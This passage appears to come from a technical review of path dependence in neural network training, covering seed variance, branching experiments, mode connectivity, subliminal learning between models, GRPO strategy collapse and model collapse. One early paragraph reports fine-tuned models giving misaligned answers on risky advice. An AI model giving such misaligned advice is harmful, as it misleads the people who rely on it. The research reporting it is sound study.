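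Variation between seeds doesn't by itself show that the order of learning matters, as the chains of sampling learners illustrated. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many equally attractive end points and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Their experiment changed the initial weights and the data order together, so it can't separate the two effects.

D'Amour and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned 20 models from each pretraining run. Their published statistics imply that the pretraining seed accounted for about 30% of the variance in gender associations on the sentence task, and about 26% on a second task, involving pronouns. Chance events in pretraining therefore had effects that persisted after fine-tuning. Both percentages are rough because there were only five pretraining runs, and the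 effects might fade with more training, since fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues changed the early data deliberately. In a separate experiment, they used ordinary fine-tuning on risky advice instead of reinforcement learning. Models with the combined midtraining documents later gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions about risky advice, compared with 49% for models with the same later prompts but without this midtraining. On other kinds of questions, the figures were 17% and 41%. Early data therefore affected what the models learned from later data, as high path dependence predicts. But midtraining also added information the other models never received, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. A branching experiment is a more direct test. Model size may also matter, since the largest image classifiers in Harwani and Zheng's experiments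 almost completely lost the effect of an unrelated start.

A result that holds across seeds may still change when the data changes. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Dolly consistently made the smaller model more harmful. They then replaced Dolly's human-written answers with the model's own, kept the questions, and repeated the training with five seeds. Harmfulness fell slightly below the original model's level after one epoch and later rose a little above it, but it stayed far lower than with the human-written answers.

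## Copying a run partway and changing one thing

The copies in a branching experiment share everything up to the moment of copying, so unlike independent replicates, they can show when a run's outcome becomes fixed. If copies made after 100 steps end in different basins and copies made after 1,000 steps end in the same one, the basin was settled between steps 100 and 1,000.

### The procedure

1. Train one network, the parent, for *t* steps.
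2. Copy its complete state.
3. Change one thing in a copy, such as a single weight or the order of the remaining batches.
4. Train both versions to the end, keeping everything else the same.
5. Measure how far apart they end, then repeat with other values of *t*.

The usual measure is the loss barrier. If θ and θ′ are the weights of the two trained networks and L is the loss, then

barrier = max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)]

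Suppose the two networks have losses of 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. The network halfway between them, with each weight the average of theirs, has a loss of 0.90, which is 0.75 above that average. If the loss rises no further anywhere else on the line, the barrier is 0.75.

The earlier one-weight example, with loss (*w*² − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1, shows how the barrier can depend on timing. A parent that starts at 0.001 ends at +1. Subtracting 0.01 from a copy at the start puts it at −0.009, so it ends at −1 and the barrier is 1. The result is the same if the subtraction comes at any point in the first six steps. After seven steps the parent's weight has grown to 0.0105, so subtracting 0.01 then or later leaves the copy above zero. The copy then also ends at +1, and there is no barrier.

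### When a run settles into a basin

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to image classifiers. From the point of copying, the two copies trained on the images in different orders and with different random alterations. The researchers measured the barrier in test error and treated anything below 2 percentage points as no barrier.

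| Network | Images | Point after which copies ended in the same basin |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | The start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, copies made at the start of training ended so far apart that some points on the line between their final weights did no better than guessing.

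Later copies also have less training left in which to separate, which could explain the pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule and trained the late copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for as many steps as a full run, but the barriers didn't change. The exact percentages in the table are less certain for the ImageNet networks, because when measured by error on the training images, ResNet-50 settled later and Inception-v3 didn't settle at any point they tested.

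The early steps also affected how well a network trained after *pruning*, the removal of its smallest weights. Frankle and colleagues removed about 83% of ResNet-20's weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. The pruned network was 3.2 points less accurate than the full network. When they instead reset the remaining weights to values from slightly later in training, the pruned network matched the full network's accuracy. Heavily pruned networks matched it only if copies of them ended in the same basin.

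Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues found in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) that small image classifiers settled into a basin within two to three epochs. They also stopped ordinary training at various points and continued with a linear approximation of the network, in which the outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights. An approximation made at the start performed much worse than the full network, but one made 15% to 45% of the way through performed as well. This may help explain why later changes matter less, since Summers and Dinneen found that training didn't magnify tiny changes in linear models.

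### The butterfly-effect experiments

In both studies, the copies kept receiving different batches until the end. Copies made early might therefore separate because the network is sensitive at that stage, or because different batches keep pushing them apart. Kwok and colleagues removed the second possibility by making a single change to one copy and then training both on the same batches. Without the change, the two copies ended up identical.

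They changed the weights either in a random direction or in the direction of a training step on a different batch. In a ResNet-20 at the start of training, a change 0.01% the size of the initial weights produced a large barrier in both cases. Their smallest change, to one weight out of about a million, was smaller than the differences from ordinary hardware nondeterminism, so rounding alone could make two runs with the same seed end in different basins.

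The same changes had a much smaller effect when made after 0.5% of training, which is 125 steps of a 25,000-step run, or about a third of an epoch. The network kept becoming more resistant, and halfway through training it took a change of about 10% of the size of the initial weights to produce a barrier. Frankle and colleagues' figure for a ResNet-20 is later, at 3% of training, partly because their copies had to withstand different batches at every remaining step. When Kwok and colleagues repeated that version of the experiment, the barriers were at least as high as those from a single change.

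Training was more stable when the network was wider and shallower, or when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start. Combining the two helped further, but changes made at the start of training still produced barriers. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear, because the paper's main text reports that larger batches make training more stable and weight decay makes it less stable, while the appendix reports the opposite for both.

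The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where a small difference of size ε typically grows in proportion to ε × e^(λ*t*) for some constant λ. Until that growth levels off, a difference that starts 100 times smaller stays 100 times smaller. Kwok and colleagues instead found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, and that the curves for large and small changes were almost the same. They leave open what mechanism would produce this.

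Distance between the copies is also a poor predictor of whether they share a basin. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on photographs in 100 classes and fine-tuned copies on photographs in 10. A change of 0.001% at the start of fine-tuning left the copies 39.4 units apart at the end, and a change a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. The barrier between the copies was zero to two decimal places in both cases.

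Longer pretraining made these image networks more stable in fine-tuning, but it sometimes made language models less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on five tasks, starting from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. They also fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with 1 billion weights, on mathematics problems, and it too became less stable after longer pretraining.

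They suggest that the models may have overfitted to their pretraining text. As evidence, they note that before fine-tuning, the last BERT checkpoint scored lower on these tasks than the earlier ones. On QNLI, for example, it scored 44%, compared with 52% and 54%. But QNLI has only two possible answers, so all three scores are close to guessing and show little about what the models had learned. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint scored highest despite being less stable, with 91% compared with 89% and 84%. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs.

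### Whether separate basins differ only in the order of neurons

Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its outputs unchanged but can create a barrier between the original and the reordered network. Suppose a network has two hidden units, with incoming weights of 1 and −1. Each unit multiplies the input *x* by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, which gives |*x*|. A second network has the same units in the opposite order, with weights −1 and 1. Averaging the two networks' weights gives two zeros, so the network halfway between them outputs 0 for every input. Swapping the second network's units makes it identical to the first and removes the barrier.

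In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most barriers are of this kind. They proposed that almost all the solutions that ordinary training finds in a sufficiently wide network would lie in one basin if their neurons were suitably ordered.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed three ways to look for such an order. One pairs units with similar weights, another pairs units that respond similarly to the same data, and the third searches for the order that gives the best halfway network. For independently trained networks that read handwritten digits, all three removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, matching weights removed it for ResNets much wider than usual, but not for normal-width ones. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%.

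Ainsworth and colleagues couldn't connect networks in this way early in training. They also constructed good solutions that no reordering can connect. The conjecture concerns only solutions that ordinary training finds, so these examples don't refute it. But they do mean that the explanation must lie partly in which solutions training finds, and not only in the structure of the network.

A failed search can't refute the conjecture either. The units of a ResNet-50 can be ordered in about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ ways, and for networks with more than two layers, no known method quickly finds the best match of weights in every case. Even with a good match, averaging may itself create a barrier. If two matched units have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, their average has only 75% of that variance. *REPAIR* (2022) reports that this loss builds up through an averaged network until units in deep layers hardly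 respond to the input. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) notes that the loss can occur even after alignment.

Aligning networks in pairs doesn't prove that they all share a single basin, because the best order of network B's neurons for matching A may differ from the best order for matching C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) therefore separates a weak claim, that any two networks can be aligned with each other, from a strong one, that each network has one order that works with all the others. Only the strong claim would put them all in the same basin, and the paper conjectures that the two claims are not equivalent. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends alignment to models that use only some of their weights for each input.

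In the butterfly-effect experiments, alignment didn't reduce the barriers at all, even though each pair had started from the same weights. Weight matching usually at least partly lowers the barrier between networks with different initial weights, so Kwok and colleagues think their copies are unlikely to differ only in the order of their neurons. They acknowledge that a better search might find a suitable order. Other evidence also suggests that the differences go beyond neuron order. Copies with larger barriers had less similar internal activations, and reordering can't explain why Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed on about 10% of test images.

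### Changing what a run sees first

Researchers can also give two groups of networks different early data and then the same later data, rather than changing a run partway through. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred photographs before switching to sharp ones. If the blurred stage lasted too long, the networks stayed less accurate even after long training on sharp photographs. Blurred images did less damage when they came later in training. The researchers compared this to *critical periods* in animals, when poor early vision can cause permanent harm.

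Two runs can also learn the same data in different ways. In *grokking*, a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones, while in steady learning its performance on both improves together. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) produced both kinds of run by multiplying the initial weights by different factors. Larger initial weights led to grokking.

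One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The other was to classify grids of up and down arrows, which represent a simple magnet, as ordered or disordered. In both tasks, grokking and steady learning led to the same features. The addition networks represented numbers as waves of particular frequencies, and the magnet networks calculated the magnet's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring arrows point in opposite directions. The abstract of *Same features, different encodings* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton) reports the same result for a third task, reading handwritten digits.

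However, the addition networks that had learned steadily from small initial weights could have far more weights removed without losing much accuracy than those that had grokked. In the most extreme case, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 5%, though that network also had ten times the usual weight decay. The advantage disappeared when the researchers increased the batch size from 64 to 200, and the magnet task showed no clear pattern.

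These runs differed in their initial weights as well as in how they learned, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Copying one run during the long plateau before grokking would be a better test. When the run is copied would matter, because *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) found that a network's internal representations improve slowly throughout the plateau. Manning-Coe and colleagues saw similar progress in the addition task but none in the magnet task.

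### What language models keep from a shared start

Evidence on language models comes from *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. For example, the researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tune the student on the numbers alone. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before. The researchers found this effect when teacher and student were the same model, but not when the two had started from different initial weights.

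A short calculation shows why a shared start could matter. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + δ, where δ is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about *g* · δ, where *g* is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A step of gradient descent on half the squared difference moves the student by

η (*g* · δ) *g*

where η is the learning rate. The part of this step in the direction of δ is proportional to (*g* · δ)², which can't be negative. Training on the teacher's output therefore never moves the student away from the teacher in this direction, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, the outputs no longer differ by *g* · δ and the argument fails.

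In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the start models have to share. They used Pythia models with 160 million weights, including some that had the same initial weights but saw the data in a different order. Such a pair is in effect a branching experiment with the copy made at step 0. The control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The researchers counted how often each student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did.

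| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Changing only the data order reduced the typical gain from about 35 points to 6, so the order of pretraining data strongly affected transfer between models. Models with the same initial weights still had more in common than models with different ones. But transfer also occurred at a rate well above chance between models that shared neither initial weights nor data order, so it doesn't require a shared start.

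Sharing the teacher's initial weights isn't always an advantage. In a family of OLMo models, 37% of students that shared those weights but not the teacher's training text exceeded every control, the same proportion as students that shared neither. Among students that shared only the text, 48% did.

Other work supports the stricter view that teacher and student need a common start. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the structures linking a preference to particular numbers are largely accidental, so independently trained models wouldn't develop the same ones. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a preference acts like a fixed vector added to the model's activations. Adding a model's own vector usually helped it predict numbers it had generated with that preference. But adding OLMo's vector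 made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from Qwen, another model.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a copy of itself that counted letters well. Nemotron, a model from a different family, didn't improve, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control. This may be consistent with Tang and colleagues' results, because the gains they found between unrelated models were usually small and took thousands of runs with different settings to establish. An experiment with a few students could easily miss such an effect.

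Subliminal learning also depends on details unrelated to a model's history. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, observed it only when they trained a small set of added weights, and not when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues observed it when training the whole of a smaller model. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) was the same as in training, but in only 13% when it was empty. Without any training on the teacher's numbers, the figure was 9%. The seed for generating those numbers also affected the result much more than the seed for training the student, so comparing models fairly requires several sets of numbers from each teacher.

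## Training in which the learner produces its own data

In ordinary training, an early accident changes a network's weights but not its data. Two replicates with the same data order see the same batches however far apart their weights drift. In reinforcement learning, and whenever a model trains on its own output, the weights also determine what the model learns from next. If Dₜ is the data at step *t*, then

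Dₜ ~ P(D | θₜ) and θₜ₊₁ = T(θₜ; Dₜ)

where ~ means "is a random draw from". A small difference in weights can therefore lead to different data, which can either enlarge the difference or correct it.

### How an early accident can reinforce itself

A *policy* is a learner's rule for choosing what to do. For a language model, it is the probability of each possible answer. Suppose a learner can solve a problem with strategy A or B, which both earn a reward of 1, or try a wrong method, which earns 0. At first its policy is to use A 10% of the time, B 10% and wrong methods 80%.

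Many developers train language models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). In a simplified version, the policy gives eight answers at each step, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Each option's probability is proportional to e^*z*, where *z* is an adjustable number. The update adds up the advantages of an option's answers and raises its *z* by 0.2 times that sum. Three updates might go like this:

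| Answers in the group | A afterwards | B afterwards | Wrong methods afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A, 0 B, 7 wrong | 23% | 13% | 64% |
| 2 A, 1 B, 5 wrong | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| 4 A, 2 B, 2 wrong | 62% | 23% | 15% |

Only in the first group did A come up more often than expected by chance. The later groups roughly match the policy's own probabilities, yet A ends up nearly three times as common as B. If the first group had contained one B and no A, B would have become the more common one, and the policy would have scored just as well.

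Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between two correct strategies:

η × A⁺ × K × (π₁ − π₂)

Here η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage of a correct answer, K the group size, and π₁ and π₂ the probabilities of the two strategies. The change is zero when the strategies are equally likely and grows with the gap between their probabilities. It stops when every answer in the group is correct, because all the advantages are then zero. If B's probability falls to 0.1%, a group of eight contains it less than 1% of the time, so B is rarely reinforced directly. In a small simulation in which all correct answers started equally likely, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO collapsed to an arbitrary one of them.

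Some models of reinforcement learning lack this feedback. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an idealised equation in which the probabilities of all correct answers grow at the same percentage rate. The ratio between A and B then stays constant unless sampling noise shifts it, as in a population of neutral variants. The models differ in how an update spreads through the policy. A real network follows neither exactly, because all its answers share the same weights.

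In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated a policy with 300 possible answers. Two equally rewarded strategies with equal starting probabilities drifted apart, generally further when the groups of sampled answers were smaller. In another 900 runs, some with unequal starts, they counted a strategy as under-sampled once the policy would produce it less than once per group on average. This happened within 1,000 steps in 832 runs, and only 2.6% of those recovered within the next 200 updates. However, a strategy can fall below this threshold while still fairly common. With groups of eight, the threshold is a probability of 12.5%, and in the most unequal setting the rarer strategy started at only about 19%.

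These simulations included a *KL penalty*, which many developers use to keep a policy close to its starting model. With this penalty, the best possible policy keeps the original ratio between equally rewarded answers. The imbalance therefore comes from learning from a few samples at a time, not from the training objective.

### Five runs of the same algorithm

Before language models, most research on reinforcement learning with neural networks used video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and the difference between them had a *p*-value of 0.0016.

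That *p*-value depends on how one divides the runs. Even ten random draws from one normal distribution would typically give a *p*-value of about 0.003 if the five highest were compared with the five lowest. The confidence intervals for the scores are more informative. The algorithm DDPG averaged 5,037 points over its runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 3,664 to 6,574. Another algorithm, ACKTR, averaged 3,888, with an interval from 2,288 to 5,131. Scores also depended on the software. Three published versions of a single algorithm, with networks of the same size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points.

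According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some averaged only their best runs.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured how misleading results from only a few runs can be in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The usual summary, the median score across games, needed about 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. Published medians had ranked the algorithm OTR above DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER might be better. Some papers also reported the highest score during training instead of the final score, which changed the results by more than the differences between algorithms.

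Since few researchers can do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of scores and averages the rest. The interquartile mean makes comparisons more stable, but it can hide the fact that a method fails outright in one run out of ten, so they also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each score.

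None of these studies isolates the effect of the feedback. The agents produced their own data, but their starting weights and, in some tasks, the environment also varied at random. Training new agents on the fixed data from an earlier run would show how much of the spread remains without the feedback.

### Overfitting to early experience

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) ran similar experiments in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to find out why some agents stop improving. Their agents stored past experience in a *replay buffer* and trained on it repeatedly. In one experiment, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points and trained on them 100,000 times before continuing normally. It still hadn't recovered after collecting almost a million more data points.

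That agent might have failed because it kept collecting poor data or because its network could no longer learn from good data. To separate these explanations, Nikishin and colleagues took the replay buffer of another failing agent, which had made nine updates per step, and gave it to a new agent with fresh weights. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the data had been good enough and the problem was in the failing agent's network.

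The fix this suggested was to periodically replace some or all of the network's weights with new random ones while keeping the replay buffer. Resetting only the last layer raised one algorithm's interquartile mean on the Atari games from 0.380 to 0.478, over 20 seeds per game. On simulated robots, resets raised one algorithm's score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762, although the confidence intervals overlapped slightly for the first. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful. On an easier running task, where the agent already succeeded consistently, resets caused brief drops in performance and no lasting gain.

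These experiments show a kind of path dependence that new seeds alone would not reveal, but they don't establish that overfitting is the mechanism. The 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that later work has moved towards explanations researchers can measure directly, such as units that stop responding, weights that grow too large, and internal features that become too similar.

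### Replicated reinforcement learning of language models

In most replicated studies from 2026, reinforcement learning of language models gives much more consistent scores than these earlier results might suggest. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports average scores of 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% for three GRPO runs on mathematics. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation on programming problems was at most 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion weights, and between 0.7 and 1.0 for one with 7 billion. Three runs in *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) solved between 57.9% and 58.6% of visual Sudoku puzzles. In *DAGent* (2026), which trains agents to do research on the web, standard deviations were below 1.6 points, and the better of two training methods scored higher with every seed.

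The spread can be larger than this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points and calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 99 runs of each method. With the 0.8-point standard deviation that *SD-Search* (2026) found over five seeds, the same formula gives three runs of each. Researchers therefore can't safely use another project's estimate of the spread for their own.

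These replicates agree closely partly because they usually share a pretrained model. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a model to find the right place to click on a screen, three runs started from the same weights. The seed determined only which 8,000 tasks the model practised, their order, and the answers it sampled. Chance events in pretraining, which had lasting effects on BERT, were the same in all three runs.

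Three replicates give only a rough estimate of the spread, as with the Greek fine-tuning runs, but that can be enough when the methods differ greatly. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) reports scores of 49.1%, 47.9% and 47.3%, compared with 37.1% for the rival method, so even the worst run supports the paper's claim.

In *SD-Search*, average scores had standard deviations of 0.8 points for the two reinforcement learning methods and 0.7 for a model trained on a fixed set of examples. The comparison gives no sign that training on self-produced data greatly increases the spread, but it isn't a clean test, because the training methods differ in other ways.

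Scores can vary more between seeds on a single test than on an average of several. Over two seeds in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), the average score on unfamiliar tests varied by 0.1 points either side of its mean, while the score on familiar geometry problems varied by 0.8.

The ranking of replicate runs can also change during training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with a billion weights twice on school mathematics. One run peaked at 55.3% after 150 of its 200 steps, then fell to 52.0%. The other was behind at step 150 but was still improving at the end, when it reached 53.6%.

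### Fewer kinds of answer

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model more reliable but less varied. Researchers commonly measure this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it always solves the first and never the second. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 10% to 50%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) falls from 99.9% to 50%.

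Replicates with similar pass@1 can differ more in pass@k. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), three GRPO runs on competition mathematics had pass@1 scores of 8.4%, 7.6% and 8.7%, and pass@256 scores of 43.3%, 47.8% and 44.4%. The run that did worst with one attempt did best with 256, so choosing the seed with the best pass@1 would have discarded it. Three runs are too few to show whether this trade-off is general.

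Training can also reduce the number of approaches a model uses without reducing the number of problems it solves. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort correct solutions by their mathematical approach. The language model's labels matched human labels 85% of the time, slightly more often than two people's labels matched each other. For a model with 3 billion weights, GRPO reduced the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions from 2.30 to 1.79, even though the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 60% to 64%. Some training methods that reward variety reduced the number of approaches further. They preserved differences in wording or equations, which a model can produce without changing its approach.

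Code shows a similar but weaker effect. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) used the plagiarism detector JPlag to compare programs generated before and after training. When training rewarded every correct program, the programs became more alike in 57% of 2,745 comparisons and less alike in 36%.

They also tested a reward based on whether a group contained any correct program. Under the basic version of this rule, a program gets credit only if it is the only correct one in its group, so training doesn't keep reinforcing a solution that is already common. With this reward, programs became less alike in 67% of comparisons. Both kinds of training have the same best possible result, a model that always writes correct programs, so the difference comes from how they reach it, which fits the feedback explanation.

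### Luck or the starting model

Runs can lose variety and still all end the same way. If training always strengthens the strategy that the starting model uses most often, every replicate will narrow in the same way. Chance matters most when several strategies are about equally common at the start and earn similar rewards.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the starting model already contains every line of reasoning that the trained model uses. Its main evidence is that trained models do better when given a few attempts, but their starting models often catch up when both get many, a finding that *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also summarises. A high success rate over many attempts (pass@k) can overstate what the starting model knows, because a model that guesses the right number 1% of the time has a 92% chance of guessing it at least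 once in 256 attempts. Even so, the results suggest that much of this training makes models succeed more often at problems they could already sometimes solve.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) could trace such effects in *Echo Chamber* because they pretrained their own models. The pretraining data included mathematical solutions in three recognisable formats, two written as code and one mostly as prose. Reinforcement learning quickly drove each model towards a single format, usually the one in which its answers were most accurate. One model with 150 million weights initially wrote 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in the other, but switched almost entirely to the second.

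Another model, pretrained with twice as much data in the first format, began with similar proportions but settled on the first format. That format was less accurate at the start, and the model ended with a lower score than the one that had switched. This looks like lock-in to a worse strategy, but the cause could be the additional pretraining data or chance during reinforcement learning. Repeating the reinforcement learning from both models with several seeds would help distinguish the effect of the data from chance.

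Apparent amplification can also result from a model learning which method suits each problem. In *Select and Improve* (2026), small models knew two styles of reasoning, each suited to a different type of problem. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers in one style closely matched the share of problems that suited it, whether that was 50%, 75% or 90%. The models had learned to match the style to the problem, so one style dominated their answers when most of the problems suited it.

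The starting model can strongly affect behaviour without changing the final score much. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model on different examples of tool use, then gave all three the same reinforcement learning on the same questions in the same order.

| Calls in the tool-use examples | Used a tool before reinforcement learning | Used a tool afterwards | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
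| One | 68% | 75% | 67.7% |
| Two or three | 59% | 21% | 67.7% |
| Four or more | 51% | 5% | 66.2% |

Their explanation doesn't require luck. If *I* is the probability of using a tool, *C* the accuracy with tools and *D* the accuracy without, their idealised model gives

rate of change of *I* = *I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*)

Tool use therefore grows only when it helps. Before reinforcement learning, access to tools hardly affected the first model's accuracy but lowered that of the other two by 15 and 20 points. This early difference in skill with tools led to a large difference in how often the models used them.

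Some starting points prevent useful learning. In *WinDOM*, reinforcement learning without earlier fine-tuning failed because the model mostly produced badly formatted answers, and its accuracy never exceeded 30%. A model that started reinforcement learning after too much fine-tuning didn't recover with more steps. *WinDOM* calls this policy "locked", though that description applies only to the training lengths tested.

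Outside help can add strategies that a model would rarely find by itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models had higher pass@256 after training than before. The method identifies problems near or beyond a model's limits and gives the model a teacher's guidance on them before reinforcement learning. This shows that the starting model's limits are not fixed. Because the method includes a teacher, the result doesn't contradict the claim that reinforcement learning alone mostly strengthens abilities the model already has.

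### Learning from the majority answer

The feedback is most dangerous when nobody checks the answers. In one form of self-training, a model answers a question several times and gets a reward for agreeing with its own majority. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) derives the effect on a question with two possible answers. With groups of three, the average push towards the first answer is proportional to

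*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

where *p* is that answer's current probability. The push is positive above 50% and negative below it, whichever answer is right. A model that is right 60% of the time will tend towards always being right, while one that is right 40% of the time will tend towards always being wrong. Replicates that start at exactly 50% should split between the two.

Real models answer many questions with the same weights, so a chance event on one question can affect the rest. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that, because of this sharing, answers that gain an early lead by chance can develop into a single answer that the model gives to every question. Under the paper's assumptions, training cannot leave this collapsed state. Once all of a model's answers agree, the majority reward provides no signal that they are wrong.

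### Repeated training on filtered answers

Developers can instead train a model only on those of its answers that reach a known correct result, a method called *expert iteration*. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues had a model generate 64 answers to each problem, discarded the wrong answers and duplicates, and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The fine-tuned model can then generate answers for another round.

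*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes the training dynamics of STaR, an earlier method of this kind, as winner-takes-all. But whether a leading strategy gains depends on the details of training. Suppose 60% of the correct answers use strategy A and 40% use strategy B. A model that reproduces its training data perfectly will keep these proportions, apart from sampling noise. A single small gradient step can increase A's share, as in the GRPO example, because it raises the probability of common answers more. Removing duplicates reduces A's share if A's answers are more often identical than B's.

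Gains slow when the model rarely solves the remaining problems. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If it solves the problem in 0.01% of attempts, that chance is 0.6%. Another round of training helps if learning from easier problems has made harder ones solvable. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Human Data* that mathematics scores kept improving over several rounds of a similar method, while most of the gain in programming came from the first round.

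Chance can give replicates different training data even when they end with similar scores. If a model solves each of 100 problems in 1% of attempts, each replicate would find solutions to about 47 of them, give or take 5. But for about 50 of the problems, only one of any two replicates would have a solution in its data. Whether the final models differ as much depends on how well they generalise from the solutions they found.

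### Models trained on earlier models' output

When each model in a series is trained on the previous model's output, rare content can disappear, even without rewards or selection. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed this loss in language models and simpler generative models, and called it *model collapse*.

In the simplest case, words disappear by chance alone. Suppose a word makes up 0.1% of a language, and each model writes 1,000 words for the next to learn from. The first model has a 37% chance of omitting the word, in which case no later model can learn it. Rare words tend to disappear first, but common ones can disappear too. If two synonyms start out equally common and each model uses one or the other 1,000 times, one of them, determined by chance, eventually disappears, after about 1,400 generations on average.

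In Shumailov and colleagues' main experiments, each generation's new data replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that people normally add generated text to existing text. In their experiments, keeping the original data and all later output prevented the collapse. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, keeping all the data holds the error below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow.

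Preventing collapse isn't the same as erasing early accidents. The synonym example shows the difference, starting from 1,000 human uses divided equally between the two words:

| Training data for each new model | Long-run share of the first word | Effect of an early accident |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 0% or 100% | Can decide which word survives |
| Human text and all earlier models' output | Settles, typically within about 1.3 points of 50% | Lasts, but stays small |
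| 10% human text, 90% previous model's output | Keeps varying, typically by about 3.3 points around 50% | Halves about every seven generations |

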